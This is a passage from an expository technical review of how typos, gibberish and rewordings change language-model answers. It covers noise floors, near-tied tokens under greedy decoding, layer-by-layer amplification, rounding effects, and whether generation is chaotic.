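2. Draw 20 results from these at random, with repeats allowed, as an artificial baseline. Draw ten groups of two in the same way as artificial results "with gibberish". If the baseline has 13 right answers and the ten groups have 16, the question shows a gain of 15 points that is due entirely to chance.
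3. Do the same for every question, and calculate the mean absolute change and the worst-tail degradation.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the results to get the two noise floors, and subtract them from the observed values.

To further check the worst-tail degradation, Zhang and colleagues randomly split the runs in each condition into halves. They find the worst tenth of questions in one half, measure the loss on those questions in the other, and then swap the halves. They average the results over 200 random splits. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

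| Model and benchmark | Mean absolute change: raw | Noise floor | Adjusted | Worst-tail degradation: raw | Noise floor | Adjusted | Split-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| gpt-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
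| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPQA Diamond | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 26.1 | 18.4 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 |

This view is partly right. Noise makes up about a fifth of the raw mean absolute change for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro, almost half for gpt-5.5, and four-fifths for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond. gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond shows about the same raw change as gpt-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, but after the correction for noise, its value is about a quarter of gpt-5.4's.

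The floor may be somewhat too low. If s is 0.97, the model will get all 20 runs right 54 percent of the time, and the artificial experiments will then show no variation on that question. The split-sample estimate doesn't rely on the simulated floor, and it supports a real effect. Its 95 percent confidence interval lies above zero in all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The estimate is higher than the adjusted value in 31 of them, as one would expect if subtracting the floor removes too much.

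A split-sample loss shows that the effect differs between questions only if it exceeds the overall loss, because a random tenth of the questions would be expected to show the overall loss too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA overall, but its split-sample loss was 32.1 points. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the mean effect was zero and the estimated split-sample loss was 23.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the per-case effects in the two halves of the runs. It would be about zero if noise had caused all the measured changes, but it averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA Diamond, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Estimates from half the runs are noisier than estimates from all of them, and a standard formula corrects for this. The corrected correlation is at least 0.75 for every model on MMLU-Pro, so at least three-quarters of the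 variance in the measured effects is repeatable. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, it is only about 0.36, so most of the variance is noise.

Noise is a smaller share of the variance than of the mean absolute change. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it makes up about a quarter of the variance and almost half of the raw mean absolute change. This is because the noise consists mostly of small errors, and squaring gives more weight to the few large effects.

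Sampling noise therefore can't explain the main result, although it explains most of the measured change for some models on some benchmarks. Both halves contain runs with the same ten gibberish texts, so the check doesn't show that other texts would affect the same questions. Also, if a company updated its model between the runs without gibberish and the runs with it, the effect of the update would appear in both halves and look like an effect of the gibberish. A second batch of real runs without gibberish would test for this. The bootstrap can't, because it only reuses the first batch.

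### What greedy decoding settles

Greedy decoding only partly answers the objection. It removes the random draws, but a rounding difference can still decide the answer when the top choices are nearly tied, so a flip may not come from the perturbation.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) switched six small models between two 16-bit number formats on the same hardware in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. The switch changed the output text for 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran MATH500 on different system configurations, more than 90 percent of its outputs differed with a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2 percent with a 32-bit one. Both studies count any change in the text, and differently worded solutions can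 reach the same answer, so fewer results will have changed between right and wrong. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* notes that the final answers software extracts from the text have also varied at temperature zero.

Near-ties also make small effects look large under greedy decoding. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and a wrong answer 0.49. A typo reverses the two probabilities. Under sampling at temperature 1, s falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a per-case effect of −0.02, but under greedy decoding it falls from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. Repeated greedy runs would agree within each condition, so they wouldn't reveal that the two answers were nearly tied.

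Wang's results for CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, fit this explanation. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering the temperature apparently turned much of the random variation into fixed differences between questions.

This complicates some comparisons between variation across seeds and variation across prompts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures both for each model and question, using ten random seeds with one wording and then 30 wordings at temperature zero. The variation across wordings contains no sampling noise, but near-ties can enlarge it, so it is not fully comparable with the variation across seeds.

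Under greedy decoding, a typo that flips the model's answer changes what the user receives, but the flip doesn't show that the typo changed the model's probabilities much.

### Testing one prompt against its own baseline

Rauba and colleagues' distribution-based perturbation analysis tests whether a change to a single prompt alters the model's answers more than chance would. It works for open-ended answers and does not require a known correct answer.

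The researcher collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, so that the similarity of two answers can be calculated from their vectors. This gives two sets of similarities:

- The baseline set compares the original answers with one another.
- The cross set compares each original answer with each answer to the altered prompt.

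If the change had no effect, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Rauba and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They then repeatedly shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups and recalculate the divergence. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a divergence at least as large as the original one, after adding 1 to both the number of such shuffles and the total number of shuffles.

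One demonstration added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" before a healthcare question. With GPT-4, the divergence was between 0.20 and 0.25 for four medical roles, and none of these results was statistically significant. For the comedian, it was 0.32 and significant. Because this measure also has a noise floor, a value of 0.2 is not by itself evidence of an effect.

Smaller models gave less orderly results. With Gemma-2-9B, three of the four medical roles had a significant effect and none of the four other roles did. Across all nine models, which are now old, 18 of the 72 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about four expected by chance if the roles had no effect. A significant result doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse, and a nonsignificant one means only that the test found no shift in meaning with that similarity measure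 and number of answers.

Twenty runs per condition reveal little about a single case. In the earlier example, the model was right in 14 of 20 runs without a perturbation and 9 of 20 with it. Fisher's exact test, a similar test for right-or-wrong results, gives a p-value of 0.20 for that difference. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the count with the perturbation would have to be 6 or lower. With a strict correction for testing 500 questions, even a question that the model got right in all 20 unperturbed runs would have to fall to 8 or fewer correct runs. The gibberish experiment is therefore much better evidence that some questions are sensitive than evidence of which ones they are.

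### Perturbed runs against reruns

Researchers could settle the dispute by comparing, on the same cases, how often the answer flips when they perturb the prompt and how often it flips when they rerun the same prompt with a new seed. They would need to rerun both the original and the perturbed prompt. Suppose a perturbation raises s from 0.5 to 0.9. Two runs with the original prompt disagree 50 percent of the time, and so do a run with the original and a run with the perturbed prompt. A researcher who reran only the original would conclude that the perturbation did nothing. But two runs with the perturbed prompt disagree only 18 percent of the time. The average disagreement between reruns is therefore 34 percent, and perturbing the prompt adds 16 percentage points.

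In general, the extra flips for a case are

[s₀(1−s₁) + s₁(1−s₀)] − [s₀(1−s₀) + s₁(1−s₁)] = (s₁−s₀)²

The first bracket is the probability that an original and a perturbed run disagree. The second is the average probability that two runs with the same prompt disagree. The difference is the square of the per-case effect, so it is zero only if the perturbation doesn't change s. Averaged over all cases, this difference equals the variance of the real per-case effects plus the square of their mean.

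*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. It tested three models at temperature zero on 150 tasks that required calls to software tools. Each model did every task ten times with the original prompt and five times with each of four harmless variants, such as one with a general instruction to use the tools when needed. Accuracy barely differed between the variants.

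Chen and colleagues report that variation between prompts was 11 to 58 times as large as variation between reruns. These figures are on different scales, however. The rerun figure describes the average score over 150 tasks, which is much steadier than a single result, while the prompt figure describes single results. The paper also gives the rerun variation for single results. Squaring both standard deviations gives approximately the share of pairs of runs that disagree:

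| Model | Two runs of the original prompt disagree | Runs of two different variants disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On this scale, changing the prompt made a clear difference for two of the models and no visible difference for Llama-3.3-70B. The percentages are small and represent only a handful of the 150 tasks, at 1.5 tasks per percentage point. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often reruns of the variants disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements of AI-generated portraits, mentioned earlier, show a similar gap between changed and unchanged prompts.

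Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared the effect of editing a prompt with the variation from repeated sampling. For each of 100 patients, two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The researchers drew ten answers at temperature 0.7 for each original prompt and each edited one. For every patient, they pooled the 20 answers and shuffled them into two groups of ten, to see how large a difference chance would produce.

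The edits had a larger effect than sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. These included all six combinations that added expressions of uncertainty, such as "maybe", and all six that added emphatic language. The other two were among the six that swapped the patient's gender, and both used the larger model. Removing the patient's gender never had a larger effect than noise. These tests combine all 100 patients, so they show that some answers became more or less likely, but not which patients were affected.

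A shift of about the same size can count as noise in one model and as an effect in another. In one study, swapping the patient's gender shifted two models' answers about managing at home by almost the same amount. But the larger model's answers varied less from run to run, and only its shift was statistically significant.

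## Why a small change grows in some cases and dies out in others

How much a small edit matters depends first on how close the leading answers were before it. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, each a single token. Let m be the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, so that a negative m means the wrong answer leads. At temperature 1, the probability of the right answer is

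p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A typo that lowers m by 0.5 has very different effects on a close case and a clear one.

| m before | m after | Probability of the right answer | Answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.55 → 0.43 | Right → wrong |
| 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.98 → 0.97 | Right both times |

A small change can also correct a wrong answer when the case is close. If m is −0.2 on a question and a typo raises it by 0.5, m becomes 0.3 and the model gets the question right.

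When a model chooses between two answers, a small shift in the log-odds m changes the probability p of the first answer by about p(1 − p) times the shift. This factor is 0.25 when the answers are tied and about 0.018 when m is 4, so the same shift changes p about 14 times as much in the tied case. p(1 − p) is also the variance of the sampled answer between runs. When answers are one token long, the cases that vary most from run to run are therefore also the cases where a given shift changes p most. This is one reason sampling noise and real sensitivity are hard to separate.

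The same typo might shift the scores by 0.5 on one question and by 5 on another, and the margin does not determine the size of that shift. To explain the difference, researchers have to look inside the model, which requires access to its weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small open-weight models, and much stronger models have since appeared.

### Size and direction

A rewording changes the vectors inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, approximate the effect on the output with a first-order expansion. If h is the vector at some layer and Δh is the change in it, then

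change in the answer's log probability ≈ gradient · Δh

The gradient is a list of how strongly the log probability responds to each number in h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a vector of just two numbers with the gradient (2, −1). Three shifts of the same length then have three different effects:

| Δh | Length of Δh | Change in log probability |
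|---|---|---|
| (0.04, −0.02) | 0.045 | +0.10 |
| (−0.04, 0.02) | 0.045 | −0.10 |
| (0.02, 0.04) | 0.045 | 0 |

The change is at most the length of the gradient times the length of Δh, which is 0.10 here. Liu and Chu tracked this upper bound through models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the vectors for two templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the bound still rose.

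Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to prompts because they push rewordings apart, whereas an image classifier such as ResNet pulls pictures of the same class together. They report that forcing the difference to zero at one layer made the output less sensitive. The rising bound is weaker evidence because it limits the same quantity at every layer, the change in the final log probability. A higher bound in later layers is therefore a looser limit, not a larger effect. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven. They scaled all ResNet vectors to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, while a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors.

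The approximation also works poorly for whole sentences. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it halfway through Qwen3-32B to predict which rewrites would turn a right answer wrong. A randomly chosen harmful rewrite received a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using the original margin alone gave 87 percent.

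In a separate experiment from the same work, Hu and colleagues confirmed that direction matters. They took 72 rewrites that had made Qwen3-32B's answer wrong and, at layer 54 of 64, moved the vector at the last position halfway back to its value for the original question. This restored 51 percent of the right answers, while a shift of the same length in a random direction restored fewer than 3 percent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so most random shifts resemble the third row of the table.

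### Rounding errors and three regimes

The ratio that Islam and colleagues use to measure amplification can be called the directional gain. For a shift of size ε in direction v,

D(ε, v) = length of [f(x + εv) − f(x)] / ε

where x stands for the vectors that represent the prompt and f(x) is the model's final internal vector. Islam and colleagues find three regimes, depending on the size of the shift:

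- The smallest shifts vanish. Rounding removes them, and the final vector is identical to the last digit.
- Slightly larger shifts set off rounding errors that dominate the result. The final vector jumps irregularly, and the direction of the shift hardly matters.
- With still larger shifts, real differences in the input outweigh the rounding errors, and some directions produce much more growth than others.

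On one prompt, with 32-bit numbers, shifts began to have an effect at roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in size. Changing the number format moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

Islam and colleagues then changed the input in a long series of tiny steps and calculated the gain for each one. Most steps changed nothing and a few produced a sudden jump, so the median gain was 0, but the means for different models and sets of prompts ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The gains from these jumps are huge because the change in output is divided by a very small step. If the final vector moves by 0.0001 after a step of 10⁻¹⁰, the gain is a million. The jumps were unlikely to change the answers, because the margin between the top two tokens barely moved. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the margin averaged 0.54 and never fell below 0.50.

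When the top two tokens are nearly tied, however, tiny changes can alter which token ranks first. The researchers took the prompt "The capital of France is" and shifted its vectors until the top two tokens had almost the same score. They then tested a fine grid of points within 10⁻⁸ of that position along either axis. About 16 percent of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the grid broke up into hundreds of separate regions.

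The irregularity comes from rounding errors and can be averaged away. In the most sensitive direction for this prompt, the measured gain was above 900, although the maximum gain according to the exact derivative is 615. When Islam and colleagues averaged over 100 passes, with a little random noise added to each, the gain settled near 600. The model's underlying response is therefore fairly smooth.

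We can learn little about paraphrases from these tests. Replacing a word replaces its entire vector, a change millions of times larger than 10⁻⁸, so typos and rewordings fall in the range where real differences dominate. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied this range in *Chaos in reason*, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that doubling the initial shift doubled the difference in the middle layers, above a floor set by 16-bit rounding. The microscopic tests are more useful for explaining why the same prompt can give different answers on different hardware.

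### From layer to layer

Each layer of a language model contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. The model normalises the input to each part, and a residual connection then adds the part's output to the unnormalised input. Jaca and colleagues calculated what each of these operations does to a small difference.

Attention takes a weighted average of information from different positions. If that information changes, averaging mixes the change with everything else, but averaging alone doesn't enlarge it. A change in the input also alters the weights, so the model draws more on some positions and less on others. Jaca and colleagues attribute the nonlinear growth of changes in attention to this shift in weights. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and on average it enlarged a difference in a random direction in all but the first few layers.

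Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size, which removes some differences. Adding (0.3, 0.4) to the vector (3, 4) makes it longer but doesn't change its direction, so the difference disappears after rescaling. Adding (−0.4, 0.3) turns the vector slightly, and that difference survives. If the original vector was large, rescaling shrinks the surviving difference too. The residual connection counteracts this by carrying the original vector forward, including any difference that normalisation removed from the input to the next part.

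In a complete pass through the model, the difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues suggest that it shrinks at the end because the model is converging on a next token. The layer-by-layer results were similar in a second model with 3.8 billion parameters. Liu and Chu saw no such decline, but they compared whole templates, while Jaca and colleagues shifted a single token's vector very slightly.

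*Tree Speculative Decoding with In-Call KV Repair on a Commercial Static-Graph NPU* (2026) describes a test that followed a rounding error through a single layer of Qwen3-4B. The model processed the same tokens in two memory layouts. The numbers were identical through normalisation and the first steps of attention, then differed by at most 0.00024 in the output of attention. The gap grew in the feed-forward part. By the last layer, changing the layout could shift the internal vectors by about 1 percent, but it did not change the top token in any of the short tests.

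Even when individual layers strongly amplify a small change, the whole model may not. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured two small Pythia models at several points in their training. Training made individual layers more sensitive, but the directions one layer stretched most became less aligned with those the next layer stretched most. As a result, a full pass through the model enlarged differences only moderately.

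The effect also depends on the kind of change. On one set of open-ended requests, Liu and Chu found that typos moved the internal vectors of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, followed by changes of spacing, case and punctuation, and then by synonyms. They attribute this to typos breaking words into unusual tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* shows that two kinds of change can have similar effects on one measure and different effects on another. Replacing 30 percent of a text's tokens with random tokens changed GPT-2's continuations about as much as replacing 30 percent of its words with random words (0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the random tokens made the text much less predictable to the model, with an average loss of 8.6 compared with 7.4 for the random words.

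The same researchers also looked for the parts of GPT-2 through which a perturbation affects the output. They replaced the output of one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) with its value for the clean text and measured how much the model recovered. The model tended to recover more when the head was one that copies the tokens it attends to, with a correlation of 0.74 when the perturbation replaced tokens. A head that copies would pass a wrong token along, but the researchers caution that the correlation does not prove copying causes the damage.

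### Answers that flip and answers that hold

*Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) compared answers that flipped with answers that stayed right to find out why some flip. It tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 677 pairs of grade-school maths problems. The second problem in each pair had either different character names or a different number format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Mistral went from right to wrong on 45 percent of the pairs, Llama on 34 percent and Qwen on 29 percent, and changing number formats did more harm than changing names.

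These rates are surprisingly high. Faghih and colleagues found that complete paraphrases changed about 13 percent of the results on the same benchmark, even for GPT-3.5. The scoring software looked for the answer after a special marker, so some of the losses may be due to formatting. Han and colleagues also counted only lost answers and did not rerun the original problems to measure noise.

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the vectors of an earlier layer to show which token the model would choose at that point. With this method, the probabilities for the two versions of a problem were compared at each layer. In Mistral, the difference was 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Part of the gap at the last layer is there by definition, since an answer can flip only if the final output changes. The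 gap at layer 4 is better evidence that flipped and stable cases differ early on.

Han and colleagues also calculated the share of layers in which the difference grew, counting from the first layer where the two versions had different top tokens. In Mistral, this share averaged 0.62 for flipped answers and 0.55 for stable ones, and the gap was smaller in the other two models. The difference therefore often grows from one layer to the next even when the answer stays the same, and the share is a weak predictor of flips. It was higher for a flipped answer than for a stable one at most 68 percent of the time.

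The three models also responded differently to repairs. The researchers took 60 flipped answers per model and, one layer at a time, replaced the altered vectors with those from the original problem. This restored 43 of Llama-3's answers, three of Mistral's and none of Qwen's. Such failures don't seem to happen in the same place in all models.

Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence that growth inside the model causes flips. They used MMLU questions with six rewrites each. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and 92 of these had both harmful and harmless rewrites. Comparing rewrites of the same question rules out the original margin as an explanation. In 68 percent of these comparisons, the harmful rewrite produced the larger difference at layer 52, and in 78 percent its difference grew more between layers 52 and 54.

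Hu and colleagues then changed only the size of the difference at layer 54 for 187 harmful rewrites.

| Share of the difference kept | Right answers restored |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 51.3% |
| 25% | 69.0% |
| 0% | 80.7% |

The reverse also worked, though less strongly. Enlarging the difference by half for 187 harmless rewrites made 9.6 percent of the answers wrong. Removing the whole difference did not restore every answer, because the experiment changed only the last position, and the other words of the rewritten question could still affect the model's answer.

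Some of these rewrites may have changed the task. In a later AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites, 339 failed a cautious standard, including every example of three of the six types. The researchers also picked layers 52 to 54 because growth there best predicted failures in the same data.

A follow-up test with new questions suggests that failures depend on the combination of question, rewrite and layout. Each question appeared with its options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order, and none did so in all four. A rewrite that causes a failure in one test may therefore be harmless when the options are reordered.

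### One changed token alters the rest

When a model writes a longer answer, a small difference can persist through many passes without changing the text. Jaca and colleagues shifted the prompt's vectors slightly and let the model write with greedy decoding. In about 90 percent of the comparisons, the two texts were identical at first, and the internal difference sometimes shrank. Then the model chose a different token in one of the texts, and the two diverged rapidly.

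Attention carries the hidden difference forward. The researchers tested this by limiting how many recent tokens the model could attend to. When each token could attend only to itself, the texts never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost immediately. Medium-sized windows kept the texts from diverging, because the altered prompt fell outside the window once the model had written enough identical tokens. Longer windows still included the prompt, and the texts diverged after a delay.

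Texts separate where the model's top two tokens are tied or nearly tied. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) studies speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass. The result should match ordinary greedy decoding exactly, so any difference comes from rounding. Of 2,700 texts, each 100 tokens long, 94 percent did match. The other 161 separated at 47 distinct points, and at each point the top two tokens were nearly or exactly tied. The median gap between their scores was 0 and the largest was 0.023. Across all positions, the median gap was 3.0, and only 1.1 percent of positions had a gap of 0.023 or less.

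A longer text gives more chances for a near-tie. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a similar test in which 32 percent of the outputs had changed by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128. A constant risk of 0.6 percent per token would give 32 percent by token 64 and 54 percent by token 128. At that rate, about 95 percent of texts would differ by token 500, which helps to explain why the long outputs of reasoning models so rarely match word for word. The texts in *Vega-Fafnir* may have changed so much more often than those in the other study because of the number format. *Vega-Fafnir* used bfloat16, whose rounding steps are eight times as coarse as those of the other study's float16, though the models and prompts may also have contributed.

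After the first different token, the model is working from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) therefore treats the texts as permanently diverged from that token on and ignores everything after it when counting divergences. The texts can still become similar in content again. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, two-thirds of the diverged texts later shared a run of eight tokens with the original.

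The point where the texts diverge also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that texts usually diverged later with more precise number formats, which left less room for the answer to change.

Damping can also happen in the text the model writes, when it corrects an earlier mistake. In the gibberish experiment, gpt-5.4 first gave a wrong answer to 22 / 2 + 9 and corrected it only when the gibberish was absent.

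### Random changes with a consistent effect

Random typos can shift the right answer's average margin even when their effects inside the model average to zero, because the model's response is curved. Suppose typos raise or lower some internal quantity by 1 with equal probability. If the rise increases the margin by 0.2 and the fall reduces it by 1.0, the margin falls by 0.4 on average. A case with a margin of 0.3 without typos then has an average margin of −0.1 with them.

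Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this average change perturbation-induced bias. For an internal score M and a random perturbation δ of the input x,

bias at x = average of M(x + δ) − M(x)

The per-case effect is the same kind of quantity, measured on the chance of a correct answer instead of on an internal score. The bias can also help. If the curve bends the other way, random typos on average move a score further from the decision threshold, or from the wrong side of it to the right one. Zhou and colleagues describe cases in which the bias reduces robustness and one in which it increases robustness, and they observed all of them in experiments with Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Their main tests included only tasks on which perturbations lowered performance by more than 1 percent, so they don't show how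 often perturbations help.

Their theory gives a limit on how far a score is likely to move:

limit = C + cγ √(2n ln(2m/φ))

C is the largest bias among m inputs, n is the number of values the perturbation changes, and c is the most it can change any one of them. γ is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the score never changes by more than γ times the size of the input change. The limit holds for all m inputs at once with probability at least 1 − φ.

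Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small γ does not guarantee robustness if the bias C is large. But by the definition of γ, the bias cannot exceed γ times the largest possible perturbation, so a γ close to zero would also make the bias small. Their stronger argument is practical: lowering γ usually means retraining the model, while subtracting a constant from a score takes little compute. A constant can only remove the part of the bias that different cases share, so they also tried corrections that depend on the input.

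### What longer reasoning can and cannot damp

The intermediate steps of a reasoning model could give an error more time to grow or the model more chances to correct it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, try to settle the matter mathematically. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation in which each step takes the previous state h and the original question x and produces a new state f(h, x). They assume that

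change in f ≤ γ × (change in h) + C × (change in x)

with γ below 1. Each step then shrinks the difference inherited from the previous one, but it also uses the altered question again, which adds a new difference. After K steps, the difference is at most

[Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)] × (size of the input change)

where A is the largest ratio between the difference after the first step and the input change. As K grows, the expression in square brackets approaches C/(1 − γ), which is not zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning reduces the effect of a perturbation but can never eliminate it.

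The formula does not support the first half of that conclusion. The bound falls with more steps only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). Both versions of the question start from the same empty state, so by the assumption above, A can't be larger than C. C is itself smaller than C/(1 − γ) whenever γ is between 0 and 1. With C = 1, A = 1 and γ = 0.5, the expression in brackets rises from 1.5 after one step to 1.75 after two, and approaches 2 with further steps.

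The second half does not follow either. An upper limit above zero leaves open whether the actual effect reaches zero.

The assumption is also doubtful for models that write text. Under greedy decoding, an arbitrarily small change can switch the next token when the top two candidates are close enough to a tie. The size of that switch doesn't shrink with the size of the change that caused it, so no finite values of γ and C can describe it. The assumption suits systems that pass continuous vectors from step to step better than systems that choose a token at each step.

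The measurements support the conclusion better than the proof does. Wang and colleagues asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for between 1 and 16 reasoning steps. As the number of steps increased, answers to different prompts disagreed less, and then the disagreement levelled off. One possible explanation is that the models correct errors along the way, which doesn't require differences to shrink at every step.

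### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Several of these researchers describe language models as chaotic. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within limits, but two almost identical starting points separate exponentially:

distance after t steps ≈ initial distance × exp(λt)

The rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. The weather is a familiar example.

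Islam and colleagues call the regime in which rounding errors dominate "chaotic". Chaos in the mathematical sense involves a process that repeats indefinitely, but a single pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. Averaging also recovered a smooth response, which suggests that the erratic jumps come from limited precision in the arithmetic.

Text generation is a better candidate for chaos because it repeats the same calculation for every token. Jaca and colleagues see signs of chaos in it, including sensitivity to the starting point and outputs that stay within limits. But they did not find steady exponential growth. The texts stayed identical and then suddenly diverged, so an exponential curve usually fitted poorly, and they could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent for the whole process.

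The clearest chaos appears in a modified system described in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026). Each model was fed a probability-weighted average of all its possible next tokens instead of one selected token. With a fixed prompt, this creates a loop of continuous numbers, so a Lyapunov exponent can be calculated. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the loop was chaotic at some settings and repeated the same text at others.

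When Jones changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model, but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

The growth rate of a change in the loop depends partly on the margin, because one factor in that rate measures how strongly the next tokens compete. With two candidates, this factor is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. The same expression explains why close answers are easy to change. It is large near a tie and almost zero when one token clearly leads.

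Jones states that ordinary generation is a different system, so these results do not show that chatbots are chaotic. The evidence on ordinary generation fits "sensitive near ties" better than chaos. If generation were chaotic, small differences would normally keep growing, but in these studies many of them vanished, stayed hidden or changed the wording without changing the answer. To compare models, Jaca and colleagues suggest counting how many tokens two runs produce before they first differ, which does not require deciding whether the process is chaotic.

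## Which cases are fragile, and what scale, training and reasoning do to them

If developers could tell in advance which cases are fragile, they could repeat their runs only on those. Near-ties are the obvious candidates, since a small shift in the scores is most likely to change the answer there. But a question that is a near-tie for one model may be a clear case for another, so developers can learn little about fragility from the question alone.

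### The same questions in different models

Zhang and colleagues correlated the per-case effects of gibberish for every pair of their eight models. The correlation averaged 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro (95 percent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.02) and SimpleQA. No pair had a noticeable positive correlation on either benchmark, not even gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.5. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but it can't explain this result, because each model's effects on MMLU-Pro were repeatable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have shown up as at least 0.22.

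Two models could still be fragile on the same questions even if they change in unrelated directions. Comparing their worst-affected questions helps to check this. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the worst tenth contains 50. Two random sets of 50 would share about five questions, a Jaccard index (shared questions divided by all questions in either set) of 5/95, or about 0.05. The average index on MMLU-Pro was 0.09, or about eight shared questions. If both models had the same 100 fragile questions and each lost accuracy on a random half of them, the two halves would share about 25, and the index would be 0.33. The models therefore share some fragile questions, but not many.

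This makes it hard to reuse a test set on a new model. If a company tested its next model on the 50 questions where gibberish hurts its current model most, with this much overlap only about eight of them would be among the new model's worst 50. The company would have to search again after every change of model. However, the same irrelevant text will rarely make a second model get the same questions wrong, so disagreement between two models could serve as a warning, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

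Ambiguous wording does not predict which questions are fragile either. Three models checked each of the 1,690 questions in the experiment and flagged those they judged ambiguous or missing necessary information. About 58 percent of the questions received no flags and 5 percent received three. The number of flags was practically uncorrelated with the size or direction of the effects on gpt-5.4. However, the judges used little or no reasoning and may have missed subtle ambiguities.

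### What a model's own uncertainty predicts

A model's uncertainty about a question is a better guide. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1−s), where s is the share of runs without gibberish that the model answered correctly, and compared it with the square of the per-case effect. The rank correlation was 0.66, but much of this came from using the same baseline runs to calculate both quantities. If the model happens to answer a question correctly in only half of those runs, chance makes the question look uncertain and also distorts the measured effect.

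To avoid this, the researchers split the runs into separate groups. They used one group to measure uncertainty and the others to make two independent estimates of the effect, which they multiplied. Because the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the product equals the square of the real effect on average. The correlation fell to 0.21. With so few runs in each group, even a perfect relationship would have given only about 0.43, so the real link is probably stronger than 0.21. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the effect, so it can help a developer find answers that may change, but not predict whether they will get better or worse.

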